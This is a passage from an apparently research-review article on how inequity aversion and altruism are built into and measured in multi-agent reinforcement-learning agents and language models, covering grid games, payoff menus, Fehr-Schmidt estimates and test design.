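The weight w sets how much the target matters compared with apples. At 0 degrees the agent gets everything, at 45 degrees it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90 degrees it gets nothing. The test for people uses the angle to summarise a person's choices, but here it is an input to training. The formula penalises deviation from the target in either direction, so an agent with a target of 45 degrees loses reward whether it gets more or less than the others. Its preference is closer to inequity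 aversion than to a general wish for others to do well.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of the orchard game with separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score in the table is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 0 when one receives everything.

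| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the purely selfish agents divided the rewards far more evenly than the altruistic ones. Each altruistic agent aimed for the others to get all the reward, but some of them still had to eat the apples, so most did the prosocial work and a few specialised in collecting the reward. An observer who inferred preferences from how evenly the rewards were divided would have wrongly ranked the selfish population as more altruistic.

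*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of several kinds of agent trained on five-player Cleanup. Agents whose reward rose with the average outcome of the others collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents built to the 2018 design stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong, because eating an apple put an agent ahead of whoever was cleaning.

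Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents shared more evenly when they estimated the others' rewards from their own experience and counted expected future apples. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the group's return was about 12 percent below the highest. But the design failed when each agent could see only the part of the map around it, because the agents forecast gaps between themselves and others that did not exist. The same inequity-averse preference can therefore lead to starvation, shared work or failure, depending on how the agent estimates what the others have.

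### Equal rewards and fair treatment

In the studies so far, an apple was worth the same to every agent. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) instead used a Harvest game in which five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. Even if all ten showed the same restraint, the high-reward agents would score three times as much as the low-reward agents.

Under the inequity-averse reward, the low-reward agents stopped moving because they were always behind, and the penalty for this outweighed anything they could earn from apples. The high-reward agents then collected what was left. Under the social-value-orientation reward, the low-reward agents moved about but attacked with a beam, which in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so the low-reward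 agents were evidently aiming at them. Removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap in rewards even if that agent has been harvesting responsibly.

Demir and colleagues explain the error with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the repeat offender betrays a partner who stays silent, the offender gets 5 years and the partner gets 3. In raw years, the offender looks worse off. The correction scores each outcome within that prisoner's own range, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The partner's possible sentences run from 0 to 3 years, so 3 years scores 0. The offender's run from 5 to 8, so 5 years scores 1. If both stay silent, both score 0.67.

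In the grid games, they rescale each agent's trace by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. They also let designers give more influential agents a stronger social term, and replace full knowledge of the others' rewards with estimates that agents pass to one another when they meet. Agents trained this way harvested more sustainably, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. But with this rescaling, an agent that has never had more than a few apples counts as doing well whenever it gets a few again, even after long deprivation.

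Before calling a choice inequity-averse, a tester has to specify what should be equal, such as the number of items collected or the reward from them. Mohamed and colleagues ran a Cleanup game in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the reward, whichever social preference the agents had.

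### Sharing that pays and sharing that is valued

After training, McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher, more altruistic target angles cleaned more waste, left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten, and played in groups where more of the reward went to others. The agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets. These results are useful evidence that training worked, at least among the fairly altruistic agents in these two populations, whose targets averaged 75 degrees, but they cannot show a concern for others that was not already in the reward.

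A selfish reward can also produce generous behaviour. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) reports that agents with a selfish objective cooperated once they could choose whom to play with. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) attributes such results to agents learning to prefer partners with a cooperative record, which gives each agent a selfish reason to keep a good record. McKee and colleagues trained selfish agents that at first fired at one another constantly and then learned to stop, which raised their scores. In the orchard game of Mohamed and colleagues, a control agent whose reward ignored the others did best on a measure that favours both high output and equal division.

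To separate the two motives, a tester has to remove the agent's benefit from sharing while keeping the other party's. The last round of a repeated game does this, because no one can repay a gift afterwards. *SODE* (2026), a study of language-model agents, notes that cooperation in finitely repeated games often collapses near the end for this reason. An agent whose reward includes the other's payoff should still give in the last round.

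In such a test, the gift has to reach the recipient at once, as it does with the button in "Dictate apples", where the recipient also has no way to repay it. The last step of Cleanup or Harvest would not work, because even an altruistic agent has no reason to clean or hold back then. Neither cleaning waste nor sparing the last apple in a patch would produce more apples in time for anyone to eat. The agent must also be able to tell that the round is the last, for instance from a clock on the grid.

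A choice that no one else observes cannot improve an agent's reputation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that human groups playing Cleanup contributed more when players were identifiable than when anonymous. It predicts that anonymity would make no difference to agents like those from 2018 and 2020, because their rewards depend on how much each player gets and not on who the players are. A tester who hides the agent's choice from the other players must still let the agent see what they receive, because otherwise it could not act on any concern for their payoffs.

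Changing the partner removes the benefit of an established relationship, so an agent that shares only because its usual partner returns the favour has no reason to share with a newcomer that never does. But continued generosity towards a newcomer is ambiguous. McKee and colleagues describe agents that do the prosocial work of cleaning whoever is in the group, and attribute this to overspecialised training. Such an agent may clean because it has learned to do little else.

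All three tests can also mislead because a trained agent follows its policy once training ends, and the reward no longer affects what it does. If sharing always raised its own score during training, the agent may keep sharing in a last round because it never encountered a case where sharing didn't help. The tester can resume training under the new conditions and see whether the sharing lasts. It should fade if the reward contains only the agent's own score, and persist if the reward also includes the other's payoff with enough weight.

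### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Studies that measure trained agents' concern for others, rather than only building it in, are few. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, believe they are the first to infer altruism this way in games that unfold over time. They assume that each agent maximises:

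own intrinsic reward + altruism level × average intrinsic reward of the others

An altruism level of 0 means indifference, 1 means that the others' average reward counts as much as the agent's own, and negative values mean hostility. The method accounts for future rewards, so a favour that brings the agent more reward later need not raise the altruism estimate, because self-interest can explain it.

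An observer still has to separate what an agent likes from whom it wants to help. In one of Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments, simulated chefs share a kitchen. One is rewarded for cooking, one for delivering dishes and one for both. When the first chef cooks and the second delivers, the cooking helps the second chef, but the first would have cooked anyway. An observer who sees only one pair can often explain the same behaviour by either more altruism or a stronger liking for the task. Giving a chef a new partner with different likes changes which actions would help the partner, while the chef's own likes stay the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under their assumptions, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups determines its altruism level exactly.

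They tested this on simulated agents whose altruism levels they had set and hidden from the method. In random three-player games, their preferred method had an altruism error of 0.024 with recordings from four groups and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from one group, on a scale where guessing scores 1. In the kitchen, the errors were 0.008 with four groups and 0.076 with one. Using four groups helped a second method less. Its errors in the three-player games were 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, but it was less reliable with four players.

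A mistaken estimate can do harm when designers build on it. Villin and Dimitrakakis used each method's estimates to create an AI partner with an adjustable altruism level. When the estimates came from a rival method that had not separated likes from altruism, raising the partner's altruism level did not help the human-style chef working with it and sometimes made that chef worse off.

The simulated agents followed the same formula that the method assumes, so the low errors show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The formula uses one altruism level for all situations. An inequity-averse agent, however, gives the other agent's payoff a negative weight when it is behind and a positive weight when it is ahead. The method would have to average the two weights, and could score such an agent as nearly indifferent to the other's payoff. The method also assumes that agents know one another's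 rewards and treat all partners alike.

It also has not been applied to an agent whose altruism nobody specified. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) proposes letting simulated evolution, instead of a designer, set the social terms in the reward, which might produce such agents. But evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not emerge this way if agents meet at random, so the researcher would still influence the result by choosing which agents meet.

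## Choice tasks for language models, and how choices become estimates

Villin and Dimitrakakis had to infer a simulated chef's preferences from its movements. With a language model, an experimenter can write out the options and ask for a choice. The usual format is a payoff menu, a short list of options showing what the chooser and another party would each receive. The model replies with an option's label, and the experimenter uses a formula to turn many such replies into an estimate of alpha, beta or a social value orientation angle. The estimate can depend as much on the menu and the formula as on the replies.

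### From prompt to number

Suppose the menu offers (10, 10) or (14, 4), where the first number goes to the model and the second to another participant. In the prompt, the experimenter explains the notation, lists the two options and asks for a single label. Neutral labels such as X and Y avoid the moral hints in words like "share" and "keep", but a model may still favour one letter, or whichever option comes first. The experimenter therefore runs the menu in both orders, repeats it with the labels swapped, and averages the results. A model that always picks the first option will then choose each allocation 50 percent of the time, and the separate results for the two orders will show that it is choosing by position.

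Each question should go into a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may continue the pattern, so ten answers from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate ones. The instructions should vary too. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses several neutral rewordings of each dictator-game prompt, and also changes the amounts and units.

There are two ways to measure how often a model would choose each option. One is to ask the same question many times, usually 100, at a temperature of 1. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's output is.) The other is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels just before it answers. If it gives X a probability of 0.6, Y 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2, the probability of choosing X is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A hundred samples would estimate this probability with a standard error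 of about 0.04. Reading the probabilities avoids that error, but it requires a model that answers immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning may differ each time, and the label probabilities change with it.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities this way for eight models playing the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 75 percent of a pot, which ends the game, or pass the decision to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. If both players keep passing until the end, they get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other. The prompt labels taking "X" and passing "Y". Saponara and colleagues repeated the game with these letters swapped, and again with the names Player A and Player B swapped,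 and the models' behaviour changed little.

They also gave the models the comprehension questions from an earlier experiment with people. One question was how many points Player A receives by choosing X at the third turn (the answer is 90). Most of the models had more than a 97 percent chance of getting every question right. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23 percent chance, and the two GPT models almost always missed the question about what Player B gets if Player A takes at the third turn.

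Saponara and colleagues kept these three models because they might still respond sensibly to other information in the prompt. That is defensible for simulating human players, which was their purpose, but not for measuring a preference, because a model that cannot work out what the other player will get can hardly be choosing for that player's sake. Yet when the researchers gave the models real people's social value orientation answers to act on, GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in the version with an even final split. A tester therefore cannot take human-like choices as a sign that a model understood the payoffs.

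In an older and stricter study, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models of the GPT-4 generation in the ultimatum game and required each to calculate correctly what both players would receive. They did not estimate preferences for the three models that failed.

### What two menus can tell

Each choice from a menu puts a limit on α or β. In a choice between (10, 10) and (12, 20), the second option is worth 12 − 8α in the Fehr–Schmidt model because the chooser is 8 points behind, so choosing (10, 10) requires an α above 0.25. In a choice between (10, 10) and (14, 4), the second option is worth 14 − 10β, so choosing (10, 10) requires a β above 0.4. A single choice doesn't give the exact value, and it is also consistent with preferences outside the model.

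| (10, 10) or (12, 20) | (10, 10) or (14, 4) | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 20) | (14, 4) | Self-interest, or any concern too weak to outweigh the cost |
| (12, 20) | (10, 10) | Altruism, concern for the total, concern for the worst-off |
| (10, 10) | (14, 4) | Spite |
| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | Inequity aversion |

A model that always picks the option with two identical numbers, whatever the stakes, would also end up in the last row. To detect this, the experimenter should include menus where choosing equality means giving up more than a plausible preference would justify. For instance, choosing (10, 10) over (19, 20) would require an alpha above 9.

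*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave models binary menus of this kind, taken from Charness and Rabin's experiments with people. The options were called "Left" and "Right", and each model played each game 100 times. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) reports that Leng and Yuan found GPT-4 charitable when ahead and envious when behind, the pattern in the last row.

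A plain dictator game offers more options than a binary menu but reveals less about beta. A dictator who gives away one dollar of ten loses a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1. This holds for every dollar until the shares are equal, so a beta above 0.5 predicts an even split and a beta below 0.5 predicts giving nothing. Dictators with betas of 0.51 and 0.95 behave identically, and the model cannot explain a gift of 20 percent. Many people have written that a fair dictator gives half, so an even split from a language model is especially weak evidence of its preferences.

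### Budget lines, sliders and switching points

Changing the price of giving makes the dictator game more informative. The chooser picks any division along a budget line, whose slope sets the price p, the number of points the chooser gives up for each point the other party receives. Each point given narrows the gap by 1 + p, so giving is worthwhile if beta is above p / (1 + p). This threshold is 0.5 at a price of 1, which is the ordinary dictator game, 0.2 at a price of 0.25, and 0.75 at a price of 3. A chooser who equalises payoffs at a price of 1 but gives nothing at a price of 3 therefore has a beta between 0.5 and 0.75. Budget lines also distinguish a wish for equality from a wish for a high total, because a chooser who wants a high total gives everything when the price is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1.

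Saponara and colleagues used the social value orientation slider, the set of six items behind the angle. Each item lists nine divisions of points, and the model replies with a number from 1 to 9. They multiplied the probabilities of the six answers to get the probability of each of the 531,441 possible combinations, which assumes that the answer to one item doesn't depend on the others. They then converted each combination into an angle, giving a distribution of angles for each model. Saponara and colleagues had access to only the five most likely tokens for each answer, so at least four of the nine options had no recorded probability. This matters little if a model strongly favours one option, but more if it is undecided.

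Reversing the order of the nine divisions lowered the average angle across models, but GPT-5.4's angle rose. A published angle from a single order may therefore partly reflect a preference for certain positions in a list. The angle also does not separate inequity aversion from other forms of concern, in models or in people.

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, designed the Equality Equivalence Test to make that separation without assuming a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's. The test repeatedly offers a choice between an equal and an unequal division, changing the chooser's own payoff in the unequal one until the choice switches. The unequal division gives the chooser less than the other person in one block of choices and more in the other block. The economics experiment in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*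 used the test with only ten decisions per person.

Suppose the equal division is always (10, 10). The first block offers it against (8, 13), (9, 13) and so on up to (12, 13), and the second against (8, 7) up to (12, 7). A selfish chooser takes the unequal option whenever it gives the chooser more than 10. A chooser with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3 turns down both (11, 13) and (11, 7), which are worth 9.8 each, and accepts (12, 13) and (12, 7). This chooser needs extra points to accept being either behind or ahead, so the test classifies it as inequality-averse. A chooser who accepts (9, 13) gives up one point to give the other three more, and so is benevolent even when behind.

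The chooser may be benevolent, neutral or malevolent in each block, which gives nine types. When Kerschbamer ran the test on people, the most common types after selfishness were altruism and concern for the worst-off. Fewer than a quarter of subjects made choices consistent with any form of inequality aversion, and fewer than 7 percent with spite.

The test assumes that a chooser's attitude changes only at the point of equality. Kerschbamer acknowledges that someone who thinks it fair to get 20 percent more than others but unfair to get 30 percent more would violate this assumption. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check the assumption in people and found that it generally held. A tester would have to repeat the check for language models, since a model might respond to particular numbers rather than to who is ahead.

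### Refusing and punishing

Ultimatum responders reveal alpha through the smallest share they accept. A share s of the pot leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth 0. The smallest acceptable share is therefore:

acceptance threshold = α / (1 + 2α)

An alpha of 0.25 gives a threshold of 17 percent, 0.5 gives 25 percent and 2 gives 40 percent. No alpha gives a threshold above half. LLaMa 2 13B, one of the models that passed the calculation test of Ross and colleagues, rejected every offer in their ultimatum game. They report its alpha as extremely large, but the formula does not apply to a responder that rejects even half the pot.

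In third-party punishment, an observer pays to punish the person who divided something between themselves and someone else. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with four language models, each of which played 1,017 personas. One player divided 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero for a price that varied by trial from 0 to 9 points.

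People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high and roughly flat up to 20:10. Overall, the models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

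The Fehr–Schmidt model instead predicts that the reason to punish should grow steadily with the divider's lead over the observer. The observer has 10 points, so this lead is 5 points after a 15:15 split, 6 after 16:14 and 10 after 20:10. The lead at which punishment becomes worthwhile might fall between 5 and 6 at one cost, but it should fall elsewhere at other costs. A jump at 16:14 combined with a weak response to cost looks more like a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used nearly the same payoffs over 60 trials and found the most punishment in DeepSeek-V3, which often rejected unequal divisions regardless of their structure.

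The high punishment rates in *Outraged AI* also depend partly on having each model rate its emotional state on two numerical scales before it decides. When Liu and colleagues left out the ratings, punishment fell, and for three of the four models it fell more than it did in people. They conclude that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler possibility is that asking a model to rate its feelings about a division suggests that the division is upsetting, and the model responds accordingly. Liu and colleagues checked that the rating grid itself was not responsible by giving people a mathematics task on the same grid, but they report no such comparison for the models. A tester who wants to know a model's unprompted choice should ask about feelings afterwards, or in a separate conversation.

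### Choosing a division and producing one

A menu contains only the options the experimenter thought of. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared the divisions that models chose from a menu with those they produced themselves. The models usually acted as planners with no stake in the result, so the experiment measured which divisions they considered fair among other people, not how they weighed their own payoff.

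The task was to allocate a few indivisible items among people who valued them differently. In one example, the first person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second, and throwing B away, leaves each with exactly 35. Giving A to the first person and B to the second leaves them with 45 and 40, so both are better off. Exact equality can therefore require throwing away an item that could have made everyone better off.

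Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem. In a problem where only one allocation made everyone equally well off, 32.6 percent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. When the models instead chose from a menu of four or five allocations, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still picked it in less than 2 percent of cases.

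GPT-4o and Claude may prefer equal allocations but have trouble finding them. Their written explanations support this. In them, the models hand out items one at a time to whoever values each most, which rarely produces equality, and make arithmetic and logical errors. Alternatively, the menu may draw attention to equality and make it seem like the expected answer. An experimenter could test whether the difficulty of finding equal allocations is the reason by showing a model its own proposal next to the equal allocation and asking which is fairer. If the model chooses its own proposal, that difficulty does not explain why it proposed an unequal allocation.

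*EconEvals* (2025) also tests how models trade equality against efficiency, scoring them from 0 (equality) to 1 (efficiency). Gemini models scored highest and OpenAI's models before GPT-5 scored low, which is consistent with the menu results for Gemini and GPT-4o. Claude models scored second highest, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had usually picked the equal allocation from Hosseini and Khanna's menus. Researchers who call a model "egalitarian" therefore need to name the task they used.

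### Estimating preference and noise together

If a model chooses (10, 10) over (14, 4) in 80 of 100 runs, the inequalities above cannot describe its behaviour, because they only allow for always or never. A random-utility model assumes that better options are chosen more often, but not every time. For two options:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The parameter λ measures how strongly choices respond to utility. At zero, every choice is a coin toss, and at very high values the model always takes the better option. For longer menus, each option's probability is exp(λ × its utility) divided by the sum of this expression over all the options, a formula known as softmax. If p is the predicted probability of A, the likelihood of observing A in k out of n runs is proportional to:

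p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The experimenter multiplies these likelihoods across all the menus and finds the values of alpha, beta and λ that maximize the product.

A single menu cannot separate beta from λ. A model that chooses (10, 10) over (14, 4) 80 percent of the time could have a strong dislike of being ahead and choose with a lot of noise, or have a weaker dislike and choose with less noise. Its choices on a second menu, between (10, 10) and (16, 4), distinguish these cases.

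| Beta | λ that gives 80% for (10, 10) over (14, 4) | Predicted share choosing (10, 10) over (16, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.77 | 16% |
| 0.54 | 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 75% |

λ also depends on the units of the payoffs. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by 100 and the model's choices stay the same, λ falls to a hundredth of its previous value, while alpha and beta do not change. Comparing λ across experiments with different payoffs is therefore misleading.

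Some noise remains even at temperature zero, when the model nearly always repeats its answer. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a random-utility model to such answers and interprets the noise as unexplained variation between dilemmas. In a fairness test, that variation could include a model's reaction to particular numbers or to the wording of a scenario. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the model's scores for the labels instead of sampled answers. It studies attitudes to risk, but the method would carry over to fairness. For Gemma 4 31B, each extra unit of utility raised an option's score by 1.48, which plays the same role as λ.

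A hundred runs of one prompt are repeated measurements of one model in one situation. They reduce sampling error, which an experimenter could also avoid by reading the model's probabilities directly, but they don't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. The standard error should therefore come from variation across menus and wordings, much as the sample size in an animal study should be the number of monkeys rather than the number of trials.

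It is also worth checking whether the choices can be explained without a social preference. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tests this with a task in which agents forage along a scale from safe to risky, first alone and then with a partner. A model with a weight on the partner's preferences fitted best for 53 percent of the agents and 68 percent of the people. The agents' average weight was 0.21. For the other 47 percent of agents, reporting a weight would have implied a preference that the data did not support.

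### The estimate for Gemma-7B

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play an ultimatum game 100 times for each setting, with pots of 2 to 10 dollars and offers in whole dollars. They report an alpha (aversion to being behind) of 0.454 and a beta (aversion to being ahead) of 0.542. They conclude that Gemma's aversion to being ahead is stronger, the reverse of the usual human pattern. They also tested a Qwen model, but only on gambles, so it has no fairness estimate.

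Taken at face value, a beta of 0.54 is just above 0.5, the point where a dictator switches from keeping everything to splitting evenly. With 10 dollars to divide, an even split is worth 5 and keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.54 × 10 = 4.6. A dictator with this beta would choose the even split over keeping everything 60 percent of the time if λ is 1, and 98 percent of the time if λ is 10. Corazzini and colleagues estimate no noise parameter, so their beta could describe a player who nearly always splits evenly or one who does so slightly more often than not.

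How the number is calculated is a bigger problem. Ross and colleagues, whose approach the study follows, calculate beta as 1 minus the average share offered. They take the formula from later work by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) describes the project, in which the same people played an ultimatum game, a dictator game and two others. The formula is correct for a dictator who chooses between keeping the whole pot P and giving both players an equal amount s. Keeping everything is worth P − βP, so a dictator who is indifferent between the two has a beta of 1 − s/P. But an ultimatum offer is a different quantity, and when Ross and colleagues put average offers into the formula, more generous models receive lower betas. GPT-4 offered 46 percent and gets 0.54, while LLaMa 2 13B offered 56 percent and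 gets 0.44.

Corazzini and colleagues also estimate beta from the average offer, and under their formula Gemma's published beta of 0.542 corresponds to an average offer of 45.8 percent. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down to a whole dollar, would offer 50 percent of an even-dollar pot but only 1 dollar of 3, 2 of 5, 3 of 7 and 4 of 9. Over pots of 2 to 10 dollars, these offers average 45.6 percent, which gives a beta of 0.544, almost the same as Gemma's, although Gemma's offers probably varied more. An even split is consistent with any beta above 0.5, and in the ultimatum game it is also consistent with a selfish player who expects low offers to be rejected.

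The alpha has a similar problem. Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 dollar out of 10 requires an alpha of at most 0.125, whereas a responder with an alpha of 0.454 would reject any offer under 24 percent of the pot. Small pots may explain the difference. The formula that Ross and colleagues use assigns an alpha of 1 to a responder who accepts 1 dollar out of 3, even if that responder would have accepted less. The data show that the model offers about half and accepts nearly everything, which is not enough to conclude that it dislikes being ahead more than being behind.

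### An illustrative token-exchange test for two agents

No published study appears to have given AI agents a token-exchange test with the full set of controls from the animal work. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) comes fairly close. It asked OpenAI models how many text tokens (the unit OpenAI bills by) they wanted to accept or refuse at no cost, and varied who would benefit. But the models did no task in return, and no partner got a better reward for the same work. The closest experiment without words is by Hughes and colleagues, whose agents pressed a button to give or take apples. The following design is an illustration, and nobody has reported results from it.

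Two AI agents, a subject and a partner, work in separate sessions and cannot exchange messages. Each receives a token with a meaningless name and can return it through a software command. The partner always acts first, and the subject sees a log of what happened. The subject is then offered 1 credit for its own token, rather than the better reward of 3 credits, and can return the token or keep it.

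| Condition | What happens before the subject's turn |
|---|---|
| Equal | Partner returns a token and gets 1 credit |
| Unequal | Partner returns a token and gets 3 credits |
| No partner, ordinary reward | 1 credit goes into an account that belongs to nobody |
| No partner, better reward | 3 credits go into an account that belongs to nobody |
| Unequal effort | Partner gets 3 credits without returning a token |

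The first two conditions require the same work from both agents, so a difference between them cannot be due to effort. The two conditions without a partner show how much the subject reacts simply to seeing a better reward. The estimate of the social effect is:

(refusals in unequal − refusals in equal) − (refusals with no partner, better reward − refusals with no partner, ordinary reward)

Suppose the subject refuses 30 percent of offers in the unequal condition and 5 percent in the equal one. Without a partner, it refuses 25 percent when the better reward is visible and 5 percent when it is not. The social effect is then (30 − 5) − (25 − 5) = 5 percentage points, whereas comparing only the first two conditions would give 25. The last condition would test whether free rewards for the partner increase refusals further, as they did in capuchins.

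How to interpret a refusal depends on whether the partner keeps its 3 credits. If it does, a refusal would be a protest that the Fehr–Schmidt model cannot explain, as in the monkey experiments. If a refusal also cancels the partner's credits, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 1 − 2α, so the subject should refuse if α is above 0.5. The experimenter should run both versions. More refusals when the partner also loses its credits would suggest that the subject wants to change the outcome, whether from inequity aversion or spite.

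The design measures beta poorly. If the subject gets 3 credits and the partner gets 1, cancelling both rewards would require a beta above 1.5, which is higher than the model allows. A choice between (3, 1) and (2, 2) works better, because picking (2, 2) only requires a beta above 0.5.

Each pair of agents should begin with an empty history, and the analysis should treat each session as one observation, because exchanges within a session influence one another. Before the main trials, the subject should answer questions about what each agent will have if the subject returns the token and if it keeps it. The experimenter should also check that the subject returns tokens for 1 credit when nothing better is available and picks 3 credits over 1 when offered both. These two checks mirror the food tests for the capuchins, but a language model may pick 3 over 1 only because the number is larger, so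 the credits would also have to buy something that affects what the agent does next.

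## What a model can gain or lose in a test

Brosnan and de Waal confirmed that their capuchins preferred grapes to cucumber before interpreting any refusal. An experimenter who offers a language model points or dollars needs a similar check, because a model that doesn't value its own payoff gives up nothing by sharing it.

A model's utility can be written as v × own payoff − b × (amount ahead), where v is the weight the model gives to its own points. In a choice between (10, 10) and (14, 4), the equal division is worth 10v and the unequal one 14v − 10b, so the model picks equality when b is above 0.4v. The Fehr–Schmidt model measures its penalties in units of one's own payoff, so the reported beta is b divided by v. If v is 1, a beta of 0.5 means that b is 0.5. If v is 0.01, the same beta needs a b of only 0.005. If v is zero, beta is undefined, and even a slight preference for matching numbers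 would lead the model to choose like a very fair person while sacrificing nothing.

Researchers have tried text tokens, work, fuel and money as the payoff.

### Text tokens

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran the experiments in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* in December 2022, after publishing their plans and predictions. The four OpenAI models they tested are far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The order of the experiments is still worth copying, because Johnson and Obradovich first checked what each model did when its choice affected nobody else, and then asked it to share.

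In that check, the experimenters offered to buy text tokens for the use of the model's services. In one version, they would buy none unless the model accepted some, up to a limit X. In the other, they would buy X unless the model refused some. X took every whole value from 10 to 1,000. To get the most, a model had to write X in the first version and 0 in the second. A model that repeated the largest or smallest number in the prompt would therefore do well in one version and badly in the other.

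The models then played a dictator game, in which they could share any part of X with another model, the experimenter or a charity.

| Model | Took the maximum when accepting | Took the maximum when refusing | Median share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.3% |
| text-babbage-001 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 31% | 1.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 87% | 98% | 29.8% |

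The percentages for accepting and refusing exclude unintelligible answers, which made up about 63 percent of text-ada-001's output.

The first three models rarely took the maximum in both versions of the earlier task, so they were not reliably pursuing text tokens. They look selfish in the last column, but that column alone is weak evidence that they were. Their most common gift was exactly one text token, however many they had, and they may have been copying that number from the prompt, where 1 was the smallest gift mentioned.

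The gifts from text-davinci-003 are better evidence. It took the maximum in 92 percent of trials when nobody else was affected, so giving away 30 percent was a change in its behaviour. It gave more to other AI models (medians of 32 to 36 percent) than to the experimenter (22 percent) or a charity (24 percent). A habit of writing one particular fraction would not explain that difference.

Johnson and Obradovich call the text tokens a real incentive. They showed that the model's choices followed the number on offer, but not that the text tokens benefited it. The purchase would pay for somebody's use of the model, so a larger payoff arguably meant more work for it. Experimenters can test directly whether a model would choose more work or less.

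### Work

The most direct way to give a model's choice a consequence is to make the model do what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. They argue that the task itself is the stake, much as money is in an economics experiment.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with exactly twice as many items in the longer one. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that avoided long answers regardless of the task would choose the short version equally often for tedious and creative tasks. When the tasks required the same amount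 of output, models generally chose the short version more often if the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that do not, though the second correlation was not statistically significant.

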